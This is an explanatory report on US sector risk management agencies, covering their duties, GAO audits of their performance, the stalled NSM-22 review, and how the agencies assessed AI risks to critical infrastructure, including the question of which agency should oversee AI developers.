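# US sector risk management agencies: their record, and which agency should lead on the security of AI developers

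## What a sector risk management agency does

A sector risk management agency (SRMA) is the US federal department or agency that leads the government's security work with companies in one critical infrastructure sector, such as energy. The Environmental Protection Agency does this for water utilities, and the Treasury Department does it for banks. Private companies own most of this infrastructure and are mainly responsible for protecting it. The agency's job is to know the industry, study its risks, warn it of threats and help it prepare for attacks and disasters.

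The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines "critical infrastructure" as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, an asset is critical because of what would follow if it stopped working. Officials found this test hard to apply. A federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. A separate priority list, which Congress ordered in 2007, held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

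A sector is defined much more loosely than a list of assets. It includes all the organizations that provide some common function, and companies largely decide for themselves whether they belong.

### The 16 sectors and their leads

Presidents have drawn up the list of sectors. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Biden signed on April 30, 2024, contains the current list of 16. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads by far the most sectors, with eight alone, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and two more jointly with other agencies. The director of CISA is also the national coordinator for all 16.

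| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
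| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture and Department of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Published counts of the lead agencies differ, even within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) counts nine: the seven departments in the table, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Elsewhere GAO counts thirteen for the same sectors. The higher count probably replaces DHS with the four bodies inside it that carry sector duties (CISA, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Federal Protective Service, which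 guards government buildings) and adds the Department of Education, which leads on an education subsector within government facilities.

Two councils have traditionally connected each lead agency to its industry. The agency chairs a council of government bodies, and companies and their trade associations run the other. The government facilities sector has only the government council because it has no private industry. DHS ended the legal framework for confidential meetings between the councils in March 2025 and proposed a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

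### Six duties in statute

For years the lead agencies worked under presidential directives alone. Congress put their role into statute with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, which also changed their name from "sector-specific agencies" to "sector risk management agencies." The Act sets six duties, most of which an agency must carry out in coordination with the director of CISA.

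Supporting risk management is the most practical of the six duties. The agency has to run programs that help owners and operators find and reduce threats to their systems and weaknesses in them, and it has to recommend security measures. It must also assess risk across the sector, ranking dangers by threat (who or what might cause harm), vulnerability (where systems are weak) and consequence (what would follow, including in other sectors), and contribute the results to DHS's national assessments. A good assessment would include links between sectors, such as a water utility's dependence on electricity.

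The agency coordinates its sector by serving as the everyday federal contact, chairing the government council and taking part in cross-sector councils. It should also share information in both directions. It helps companies get intelligence about threats, finds out what other intelligence they need and tells the intelligence agencies, and keeps CISA informed of threats and countermeasures as they develop.

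The last two duties concern emergencies. During and after a security incident, the agency helps respond and restore service, and it supports CISA, which leads federal technical help to victims of cyberattacks. The agency also helps prepare for emergencies by writing plans with CISA and the industry and by holding or joining exercises. The Treasury, for example, told GAO that it runs exercises on plausible security incidents to find gaps in how banks and government would respond.

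The Act largely turned existing practice into legal obligation. GAO compared it with the directive then in force and found that Congress had expanded four existing duties and added two, risk assessment and emergency preparedness. But officials for 15 of the 16 sectors told GAO that they had assessed risk before the Act, and officials for all 16 said they had already worked on emergency preparedness. The exception on risk assessment was government facilities, whose two lead agencies said they had no authority to make their partners hand over the information needed for an assessment.

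### Coordinating is not regulating

The main limit of the role is that the Act directs agencies to "support," "facilitate," "recommend" and "participate," and none of these duties obliges a company to do anything. Officials for 11 sectors told GAO that voluntary participation made their work harder because it affected their ability to follow developments in the sector and collect information.

The Congressional Research Service lists three reasons for companies to take part: better access to government information about threats, analysis of national risks that few firms could produce themselves, and the chance to talk to officials who are not acting as their regulators. But it cites a 2011 study in which a company's own weighing of costs and benefits was the strongest influence on what it spent to reduce risk. Many owners in that study thought the government would, or should, bear the wider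 social cost of a terrorist attack on their facilities. A lead agency can persuade a company to do what is roughly in its interest anyway, but will find it much harder to persuade one to pay for a defense that mostly benefits the public.

The power to compel companies comes from other laws and exists in only some sectors. Sometimes the department that leads a sector also holds this power. Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration authority over pipelines in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, but for many years the agency preferred to encourage voluntary standards. In 2021, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency responded by using its existing authority to issue binding directives that required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the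 results of risk assessments.

In other sectors the lead agency and the regulator are separate. DHS leads the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes and enforces the rules for civilian plants, including rules on protecting them from deliberate attack. DHS also leads the communications sector, while the Federal Communications Commission regulates the carriers.

A lead agency can lose its regulatory power and keep its role, as CISA did in the chemical sector. CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities until the program lapsed in July 2023. The House passed an extension by 409 votes to 1, but the Senate never took it up. CISA continued to offer advice and assessments to any facility that wanted them.

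Regulation and voluntary partnership can work together, though. The Congressional Research Service observes that voluntary partnerships in oil and gas have been most active in heavily regulated parts of the industry, such as offshore extraction, and that the less regulated onshore business does not appear to have produced anything comparable. This is one comparison within one industry, and offshore work differs from onshore work in many other ways, but it fits the idea that companies engage more readily with a government that could otherwise impose rules.

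### From PPD-21 to a review without a published end

The present set of sectors dates from Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which President Obama issued on February 12, 2013. A 2003 directive had focused on protecting important assets from terrorists. PPD-21 broadened the aim to resilience against all hazards, including storms and equipment failures, and named a lead agency for each of 16 sectors.

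The 2021 Act also required DHS to review this structure. In its report that November, the department considered adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy but recommended neither. President Biden endorsed the report's recommendations and had PPD-21 rewritten. According to CISA's web page *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a council of 30 departments and agencies looked at adding sectors, changing their scope and moving subsectors before it agreed on a structure in late 2023. The number of sectors stayed at 16.

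NSM-22, which replaced PPD-21, required considerably more of the lead agencies than the statute does. Each had to name an official of assistant secretary rank or higher to be accountable for its performance. Every two years, each had to produce a risk assessment for its sector and a plan for acting on it. CISA had to keep a confidential list of "systemically important entities," organizations whose failure could cause cascading damage nationwide.

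In the memorandum, the White House also said that voluntary approaches had brought real gains over the previous decade but were insufficient, and it told the lead agencies to develop minimum security requirements for their sectors. Because a president cannot create regulatory power by memorandum, the agencies were to act within their existing authorities and, where those fell short, draft a request to Congress.

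This program did not get far. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which gives states and localities a larger part in preparedness and directs the national security adviser to review NSM-22 and related policies. The adviser had 180 days, until September 2025, to recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the order, promised simpler policy and "risk-informed decisions" about infrastructure. The order contrasts this approach with an all-hazards one, but the Congressional Research Service found no detailed explanation in it of how they differ. All-hazards planning often weighs likelihood, vulnerability and consequence already, so it is unclear what the change means in practice.

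The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) calls for fewer redundant advisory bodies, clearer roles and revised risk assessment requirements across the infrastructure sectors. It does not mention NSM-22 or the lead agencies, so it leaves open who would lose or gain a role.

The White House had not announced a replacement for NSM-22 when the strategy appeared, and DHS had stopped implementing it. According to a July 2026 status note on the page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of how the lead agencies assessed AI risks, DHS says that implementation is paused and that nobody can develop sector risk assessments until the review is complete. DHS gave March 31, 2027 as its target for acting on the audit's recommendation, which implies that it expects the review to end before then. It is unclear whether the White House had finished the review by early December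 2026.

An executive order can suspend the memorandum's two-year cycle of assessments and plans, but the 2021 Act also requires lead agencies to assess sector risk, and only Congress can remove that requirement. During the pause, the agencies are still legally required to do this work, but they have no current federal instructions for doing it.

### Why AI raises the question

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would be natural candidates for this kind of federal attention. Their most valuable asset is a file containing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it. The weights are therefore an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and few private companies could expect to stop a determined service without help.

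Yet AI is not among the sectors listed in NSM-22 and has no lead agency of its own. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reported that groups were still asking for that designation in August 2026, two months after President Trump signed EO 14409 on advanced AI (White House, 2026). The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. No designation is known to have followed by early December.

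The legal definition of critical infrastructure may be part of the difficulty, because it is based on what would happen if an asset failed or were destroyed. A thief can copy a developer's model weights and leave every server running, and the harm then comes from what the thief does with the model. An outage at a developer whose models hospitals or banks depend on would fit the definition much better, but guarding against outages requires different defenses than guarding against theft.

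Some officials doubt that the formal title matters much. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, argued that agencies should not follow the designations rigidly, and that whoever has the best relationship with a company should take the lead. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up on who* quotes him naming the Energy Department, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the possible partners. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Andersen has also said CISA is moving away from broad sectors toward the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, the "crown jewels." A handful of AI developers would fit that approach well.

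But a relationship between an agency and a company has to exist before anyone can rely on it, and someone has to be accountable when it fails. The law assigns those duties to the designated agency, even if another agency has a better relationship with the company. For AI developers, the designated agency is currently probably CISA, because the information technology sector already includes software developers and a company that trains AI models is hard to describe as anything else.

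## What GAO found across the sectors

Every lead agency has the same legal duties, but the agencies have carried them out very unevenly. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, has described the 16 sectors as "all over the place." Most of the detailed evidence comes from GAO, particularly four audits between February 2022 and January 2024 that compared agencies across sectors.

### Who had measured adoption of the NIST framework

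The February 2022 audit concerned the cybersecurity framework, a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. NIST published the framework in 2014, after President Obama ordered voluntary standards for critical infrastructure. It divides security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divides those into 108 more specific outcomes. One outcome is that a company analyzes suspicious events on its network to learn what the attackers were after and how they operate.

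GAO asked whether each sector's lead agency knew how many organizations used the framework and in what way, and whether it had identified any resulting improvement in security. The auditors reviewed surveys, polls and technical assessments from nine lead agencies and interviewed their officials. By November 2021, the leads for three sectors had determined adoption among at least some organizations. The leads for four more had started to do so, and the leads for the other nine had not.

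| Sector | Lead | Progress | Evidence the lead had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense industrial base | Defense | Determined | About 95% of contracts, leaving out off-the-shelf purchases, had a clause requiring NIST security controls |
| Government facilities | General Services Administration and DHS | Determined | Risk reports from 96 federal agencies, 71 of them at risk or at high risk |
| Water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Determined | Technical assessments in which 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework |
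| Energy | Energy | Started | 2,253 downloads of a related toolkit; a poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies |
| Transportation | Transportation and DHS | Started | 857 survey responses, still under analysis |
| Information technology | CISA | Started | Survey responses from 100 small and midsize businesses |
| Food and agriculture | Agriculture and Health and Human Services (HHS) | Started | A request to about 350 representatives, with too few replies to be useful |
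| Healthcare | HHS | Not started | None |
| Financial services | Treasury | Not started | None |
| CISA's seven other sectors | CISA | Not started | None |

The three lead agencies that had measured use of the framework all had some power over the organizations they were measuring, or something to offer them. The Defense Department can write requirements into its contracts. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to report on their use of the framework. EPA had no comparable power over water utilities, but it offered them technical assessments and learned about their defenses in the process.

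Even these answers are weaker evidence than they appear. The Defense Department's 95 percent is the share of contracts that contained the clause, which is little evidence of how many contractors obeyed it. The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the department did not consistently track compliance. EPA's figures came from utilities that volunteered, which are probably more interested in security than those that did not.

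CISA's survey matters most for AI developers because they probably belong to the information technology sector, one of the eight that CISA oversees. Of the 100 businesses that replied, 63 used the framework. But the survey went only to small and medium-sized firms, and no sector had more than 40 respondents, although each contains thousands of businesses. CISA had no plans for another survey.

The leads for only two sectors could answer the second question, whether security had improved. EPA reported that 146 utilities had increased the share of the framework's activities they carried out from 38 to 50 percent over an initial assessment and two follow-ups. Officials in the government facilities sector pointed to changes such as standardized security tools across federal agencies. The leads for three other sectors had taken first steps to identify improvements, and the leads for the remaining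 11 had taken none.

The agencies' main defense was that the framework is voluntary. Eight of the nine told the auditors that they could not get useful information about improvements because no company had to supply it. Treasury officials said they had no authority to make banks answer questions. Energy Department officials said that if a company buys a security tool to meet the framework's standards and the tool stops an attack, nobody can tell whether to credit the framework or the tool. GAO accepted that these problems were real, but noted that the transportation leads had collected hundreds of responses without compelling anyone to answer.

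### What happened to the recommendations

The 2022 audit repeated two older sets of recommendations and added no new ones. The 2018 set was about measuring adoption, and the 2020 set was about reporting improvements. Each set had one recommendation for each of the nine lead agencies.

Treasury is the main agency that has not carried out GAO's recommendations. According to GAO's update on its 2018 recommendations, Treasury still had no date in February 2025 for finishing its work on measuring adoption. GAO has closed seven of its nine 2020 recommendations as implemented. It rates the one to the Energy Department as partially addressed because, by June 2026, the department had not documented how it tracks improvements. The one to Treasury remains open, though the department says working groups of officials and companies will develop measures of success.

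The seven of nine recommendations that GAO counts as "implemented" reflect very different achievements. The Agriculture Department sent several requests to food companies, revised its questions and consulted the industry's council. In January 2025 it concluded that the extent of adoption and improvement was unknown, because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO closed the recommendation on improvements anyway, reasoning that the department now understood the limits of its data. HHS got credit for a survey in which responding hospitals had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework, though the survey measured adoption at one moment, not improvement.

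The Defense Department had stronger evidence because it reviewed some companies' security more than once. Those companies improved their practices by an average of 42 percent, though they too had chosen to take part.

### Money, expertise and the wait for CISA

In the 2021 Act that set out the six duties, Congress told GAO to report on how effectively the lead agencies perform them, within two years and then every four years for 12 years. The first report appeared in February 2023, so the next is due around the start of 2027. GAO sent the same written questions to the nine agencies, and two analysts sorted the answers and counted them by sector. The results are therefore mostly what officials said about their own work, and the auditors did not test how well the agencies did it.

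Besides voluntary participation, the most common complaint was a shortage of money and staff. Officials for 13 of the 16 sectors planned to request more money, staff, or both. Officials for six sectors said the shortage predated the Act. Where an agency had no dedicated funding, sector work became a "collateral duty" that employees fitted around their main jobs.

Some officials also cited limited technical cybersecurity expertise and inaccurate contact lists for other lead agencies and for the councils. GAO reported these complaints only in a footnote, so it is hard to say how widespread they were. About two years after Congress put the duties into law, officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which handles part of the food sector for HHS, said CISA could help by working out how many employees the job required.

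The count of 13 sectors needs some care because at least five of them must belong to CISA, which leads eight sectors. Yet CISA said that its existing funding, plus an increase it had received for 2022, was enough for the new duties, and that it mainly wanted to make the increase permanent. The shortage was probably worst at departments where sector security is a small part of their work, which a count by sector doesn't show. The same caution applies to the 2022 audit, in which CISA led seven of the nine sectors without any measurement.

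Only EPA said it tracked and assessed its own effectiveness. Officials for nine other sectors collected some feedback from companies but had no formal way to judge their work.

Officials for 10 sectors also said they were waiting for CISA to update its guidance before carrying out some of their new duties, and officials for all 16 said CISA had not yet provided any guidance on these duties. Only eight sectors have a lead other than CISA, so CISA must have been waiting for its own guidance in at least two of the 10.

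CISA was waiting for the White House to finish reviewing PPD-21 before updating the National Plan, the main guidance document, which dated from 2013. It had no date for that update. It expected to issue a template for new sector plans three to six months after the National Plan, and the agencies would then need about a year to write them. CISA officials said they had given priority to defining CISA's role as national coordinator. They also acknowledged that the interagency council they meant to use to coordinate the lead agencies had been "relatively inactive" in recent years.

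GAO recommended that CISA set milestones and timelines for this work and keep them up to date, and DHS agreed. In 2025 the White House put NSM-22, the successor to PPD-21, under review, so any timetable would have run into the same obstacle again.

According to the 2023 audit, GAO had made more than 80 recommendations relevant to the lead agencies' statutory duties since 2013, and agencies had yet to implement 58 of them as of December 2022. Some concerned basic planning. For instance, the Education Department was still working from a 2010 security plan for schools, and CISA's plan for the communications sector dated from 2015.

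### Sharing warnings about threats

Federal threat warnings have sometimes arrived late. Representatives of one nonfederal organization told GAO that the FBI briefed them on a cyber threat about five months after its discovery.

This was part of a September 2023 audit of how 14 federal agencies (CISA, the FBI and 12 other lead agencies) share threat information. The audit uses GAO's higher count of lead agencies. The auditors reviewed documents from these agencies and seven nonfederal organizations that also share threat information, and interviewed people at all 21. They then took the most frequent complaints to the federal agencies and asked each for evidence of what it was doing about them.

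Together, the 14 agencies used 11 methods of sharing information. Only the Defense Department, the Energy Department, CISA and the FBI used more than half of them. This is some evidence that the Defense and Energy Departments were more active than most lead agencies. But the number of methods doesn't measure whether the warnings were useful, and an agency with one fast, trusted method could serve its sector better than an agency with seven slow ones.

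Six obstacles to sharing information each came up at a third or more of the 21 organizations. One was limited sharing of classified or sensitive information, which is a serious problem when the best evidence about a foreign attacker comes from intelligence. Thirteen of the 14 agencies had taken some action on the obstacles, but all 14 acknowledged they had not fully resolved them.

GAO also questioned how agencies share threat information. CISA and the FBI send it to all 16 sectors, while each of the other 12 agencies serves its own. A hospital could in principle hear about the same threat from CISA, the FBI and HHS. GAO found that nobody had checked whether this mixture made sense, but it did not say which approach was better.

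GAO recommended that CISA assess the mix of methods, including whether to retire some. CISA agreed, and by September 2025 it had given GAO agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings for companies, and material on additional unclassified ones. GAO considers the recommendation partially addressed because CISA had added briefings without comparing them with the methods already in use.

The other recommendation went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The national strategy's implementation plan included eight initiatives on information sharing, and GAO wanted measures of what they achieved. The office agreed that the measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation. In December 2024 its officials said they were working on such measures for the plan's 2026 edition. Both recommendations were still open in August 2026.

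### Ransomware in four sectors

GAO's January 2024 audit focused on ransomware, which makes a victim's data or systems unusable until the victim pays. The FBI had reported 870 victims among critical infrastructure organizations in 2022, across 14 of the 16 sectors. Almost half were in critical manufacturing, energy, healthcare and transportation, so GAO selected these four sectors and their six lead agencies. It compared the agencies' risk analyses and other documents with federal guidance, and interviewed officials and people from the sectors.

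Most of the six agencies had assessed the risk from ransomware and other cyber threats, or planned to. None had determined how far companies in their sector followed NIST's recommended practices against ransomware. Half had evaluated some aspect of the help they gave, for example by collecting feedback on briefings, but none had fully assessed whether that help was effective.

GAO made 11 recommendations in the audit. In January 2026, it listed one as implemented, six as partially addressed and four as open. The implemented recommendation was for the Transportation Department, which in October 2024 completed a joint assessment with DHS of the likelihood and consequences of cyber incidents in its sector.

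DHS and HHS account for all six partial results. CISA published figures in January 2025 on how widely companies had adopted six of its basic security goals, which correspond to eight of NIST's ransomware practices. It also surveys companies that use its free scanning service, and says they are generally satisfied. GAO wants similar evaluations of CISA's other help, such as its warnings to organizations that may be in the early stages of a ransomware attack. HHS said that a working group regularly discusses how useful federal support is, but the department documented only one meeting with the subject on the agenda.

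The Energy and Transportation Departments each have two of the four open recommendations, and both objected to some of what the auditors wanted. The Energy Department disagreed that it should set up routine evaluations of federal support. In July 2025 it said it was considering whether it could complete a study under its current priorities and resources. The department shares threat information in more ways than most, but it had still not shown whether its help against ransomware works.

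The Transportation Department rejected measuring adoption. It argued that the result would be a snapshot, and that the department could not verify the information companies volunteered or assume it was complete. GAO replied that even a snapshot would provide a baseline, and that limited information would help the department find gaps and decide where to direct its support. Both points seem right. A voluntary survey cannot establish how secure a whole sector is, but it could still reveal useful facts, such as that many respondents have no usable backups.

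### What audits can show about attacks prevented

GAO mostly checks whether an agency has a plan, a method of measurement and a way of judging its own work. None of the four audits measured whether a lead agency had prevented an attack. An agency could do well on all three checks without making any company safer, and a sector could be well defended even if its lead agency has no data to show it.

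Financial services may be such a case. Treasury did worse in the framework audits than any other lead agency. But its officials told GAO that banks concentrate on what their regulators require, and those regulators are separate from the Treasury office that leads the sector. The audits are therefore poor evidence that banks are badly protected, though they are good evidence that Treasury cannot document how well banks are protected.

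An unimplemented recommendation also doesn't always mean that an agency neglected a risk. In 2018 GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) add new data to its tool for ranking pipelines by risk, and then have outside experts review the tool. TSA agreed at first, but GAO reports that in 2022 the agency asked it to close both recommendations without action, because TSA believed the work would bring no significant security benefit. By then TSA had issued binding rules to pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack, which may well have done more for security than a better ranking would have. GAO still thought the changes would help TSA better understand which pipelines were most at risk.

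The government does not have the reliable count of attacks needed to test prevention directly. Reporting of ransomware is generally voluntary, so the FBI's count of 870 victims is probably too low. Congress ordered a mandatory reporting system for critical infrastructure in 2022, and CISA proposed rules in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear more comments on the rules.

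Even with a good count, comparisons would be difficult because companies that accept federal help differ from those that refuse it, and attackers change their targets for reasons unrelated to anything a lead agency does.

The closest evidence to a measured outcome comes from CISA's scanning service, which looks for weaknesses in the networks of organizations that sign up. GAO reports that the average number of "known exploited vulnerabilities" on these networks, meaning flaws that attackers are known to have used, fell between April 2022 and June 2023. Fixing such flaws plausibly prevents some intrusions. CISA observed the networks itself, so the figure is better evidence than a survey answer. But the organizations had chosen to enroll, and some would have fixed the flaws without CISA.

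The audits are more informative about the agencies than about companies' defenses. A lead agency that does not know which companies are poorly protected will struggle to send help where it is most needed, and GAO makes this argument for measurement itself. When food companies decline to tell the Agriculture Department anything about their security, that is evidence of a weak relationship, whether or not the companies are well protected.

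There is little evidence from outside GAO, and some of it is old. A March 2026 Congressional Research Service report describes rigorous studies of these partnerships as scarce and the existing evidence as mixed. It cites a 2013 study in which fewer than half of the 16 sectors had a strong community of companies actively working on infrastructure protection. The strongest communities were in sectors with solid trade associations and a fairly specific threat to each member company. If this still holds, some of the difference between lead agencies comes from the industries they inherited rather than their own efforts.

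The food sector's information sharing center, a body through which companies exchange warnings, fits this explanation. It opened in 2002 and closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. Food companies then shared information through a special interest group inside the information technology industry's center. Critics thought this was inadequate to the threat, and in 2023 industry leaders turned the group into a food and agriculture center again, still operating under the technology center.

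When DHS reviewed CISA's election work in early 2025, the National Association of Secretaries of State wrote to defend it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association praised CISA's cybersecurity services, physical inspections of polling places, help after incidents and classified briefings. State officials had no obligation to write the letter, and most of the services they praised were practical help that their own offices would have struggled to replace, though the letter does not show that CISA stopped any attacks.

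## How the agencies assessed AI risks in their sectors

GAO has audited the lead agencies on AI once, in a report it published in December 2024. By then every agency had submitted its required AI risk assessments, but none of the assessments was complete.

President Biden ordered the assessments in Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Each lead agency had 90 days to assess how AI use might endanger its sector and what could reduce the danger. The agencies had to coordinate with CISA, send the results to DHS by January 29, 2024, and repeat the assessments every year. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for elections, a subsector of government facilities that includes voter registration databases and voting systems.

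CISA gave the agencies a template and a list of three kinds of AI risk. Attackers might use AI against infrastructure, for example to trick employees into revealing sensitive information. They might also manipulate an AI system that infrastructure relies on. Or the system might malfunction because of mistakes in its design or installation.

### The six activities

GAO took its criteria from existing federal guidance, including NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment and January 2023 AI risk framework. It chose six activities, checked them with experts at DHS and elsewhere, and counted an activity as fully addressed only if the assessment contained every element of it.

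| Activity | What it requires | Fully addressed, out of 17 | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | Purpose, scope, sources, approach and assumptions | 15 | 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI | Actual or potential uses in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | Threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | A measure that reflects both likelihood and impact | 0 | All 17 lacked such a measure |
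| Identify mitigation strategies | Ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Map strategies to risks | Which risk each strategy should reduce | 0 | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

The agencies were good at identifying uses of AI and possible safeguards. By DHS's count, they identified more than 150 beneficial uses, and they reported that companies had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. Their proposed safeguards included backup systems, human monitoring and kill switches for AI systems that an attacker had compromised. Of 18 industry councils, 17 told GAO that their sector's lead agency had asked for their views. CISA analyzed the assessments together, and DHS used the analysis in its April 2024 safety guidelines for infrastructure companies.

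The agencies did much less to evaluate risks than to list them. Only one of the 17 assessments covered likelihood, which GAO defines as the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability. Even that one must have lacked some other element, since none of the 17 received GAO's top rating for identifying risks. The assessments also did little to link risks to safeguards. One mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but did not say what they were.

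GAO did not disclose which agency wrote which assessment because the contents might be sensitive, so the audit can't show whether the Energy Department, for example, did better than CISA. But all 17 assessments fell short on three activities, so CISA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department all did too. Only one assessment covered likelihood, so at least seven of the eight for CISA's own sectors left it out. The Commerce Department leads no sector and had no assessment to submit, although NIST, which is part of it, wrote some of the guidance that GAO used as its standard.

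GAO checked whether each element was present, so an agency could have passed with a badly mistaken estimate of likelihood.

### Why likelihood and impact both matter

Suppose a water utility faces three risks from AI, one from each of CISA's categories. The numbers below are invented.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written emails trick an employee into giving up a password | 30% | $1 million | $300,000 |
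| An attacker manipulates the AI system that controls chemical dosing | 0.5% | $20 million | $100,000 |
| A badly designed AI model misjudges demand for water | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 |

The dosing attack would cause the largest loss, and the demand error is the most likely to happen. The emails have the highest average yearly loss, which is the chance of a problem multiplied by the size of its loss. But if the chance of a dosing attack were 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, its average loss would be $1 million a year, the highest of all. An assessment that describes the threats, the vulnerabilities and the impact, as most of the 17 did, fits both cases equally well, so the utility could read all of it and still not know which problem to deal with first.

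The choice of safeguards depends on the same numbers. Suppose training and stronger logins would halve the chance that the emails succeed, saving $150,000 a year on average. A manual override would cut the loss from a dosing attack by 80 percent, saving $80,000. If each safeguard costs $100,000 a year, only the first is worth buying. If the chance of a dosing attack were 5 percent instead, the override would save $800,000 and be the much better purchase. An agency that has not evaluated the level of risk will therefore struggle to match safeguards to risks, and GAO cited the missing evaluations as one cause of the poor results on mapping.

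CISA officials told the auditors that there was little historical data on AI in the sectors, and that this might remain true for some time. But a rough estimate of these probabilities is often enough. In the example, the dosing attack ranks above the emails if its probability is above 1.5 percent, so an official only has to judge whether it is. A rating of low, medium or high would also be better than nothing.

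Average losses are not the only consideration either. A utility might reasonably guard against the dosing attack first, even at a probability of 0.5 percent, because poisoned customers are a different kind of loss from a stolen password. It would still want a rough estimate of the attack's likelihood before spending the money.

### The template and its gaps

The agencies explained the gaps by telling GAO that 90 days was too short, and most also said that uses of AI were changing too fast to catalog easily. The deadline was tight, especially as CISA's list of risk categories only arrived in December 2023, less than two months before the assessments were due. Still, adding a rough rating to each risk would probably have taken less time than finding the risks.

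The template better explains the gaps in the assessments. The 2023 version did not call for likelihood, the level of risk, or a link between safeguards and risks, which are the points on which the assessments failed. Most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template, and they seem to have done little more, although NIST's guide to risk assessment had been available for 11 years.

CISA revised the template in August 2024, asking agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, link safeguards to particular uses of AI, and express some of the risk in numbers, such as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new version still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November DHS issued a separate framework on responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, which CISA said addressed impact but not likelihood.

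CISA was also planning a workshop that month for the sectors it leads, along with new guidance. It did not tell GAO whether the other lead agencies would also get the improvements. GAO therefore recommended that DHS quickly fix the guidance and template, and that it share the updates with every lead agency.

DHS agreed and set a target date of March 31, 2025. The second round of assessments was due two months before that, so the agencies would have had to write it without the full guidance even if DHS had met its target. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which ended the requirement for annual AI assessments.

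The recommendation was still open in July 2026. The pause for the NSM-22 review had delayed the target date by two years, to March 31, 2027. According to GAO's status note, CISA will return to the subject with the lead agencies "as appropriate" once it has new instructions. The pause explains why no agency is writing an assessment, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the template unfinished. CISA could draft a question about likelihood without waiting for the White House, though it may not want to write guidance that the review could make obsolete.

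It is unclear whether the agencies completed the second round. The January 2024 assessments, now nearly three years old, are the only ones GAO is known to have examined.

### What has changed since January 2024

In 2024 the lead agencies consistently said that AI could help attackers expand and improve their existing methods. That was accurate, but it is now well out of date. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from November, describes attackers using AI agents for several stages of an attack with little human input. In one case from June 2026, an attacker built a test laboratory in which several agents searched security research for new techniques and tried malicious code against different security products. In another, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale.

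Any likelihoods the agencies had estimated in January 2024 would be out of date by now, but the agencies could revise them. An official who had rated AI-assisted password theft as unlikely, for example, could raise that rating in light of the February case and check which safeguards depended on the old one.

The most recent outside assessment, *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is also pessimistic. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, and that "few guardrails have emerged." They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now because a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or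 water. They also expect AI to replace some of the workers who could otherwise step in when it fails.

Two of the three have worked in the federal government. Kolasky used to work at CISA, and the Carnegie Endowment's profile *John Pendleton* lists almost 35 years at GAO. Their criticism extends beyond the lead agencies, though, since they address their recommendations to companies and state governments as well as the federal government.

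Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards put in place now, because companies will find it difficult and extremely expensive to reverse course once AI is built into their operations. If this is right, delay removes much of the value of the stalled risk assessments. For example, a utility that installs an AI control system in 2026 can't use advice about safer designs that arrives in 2028.

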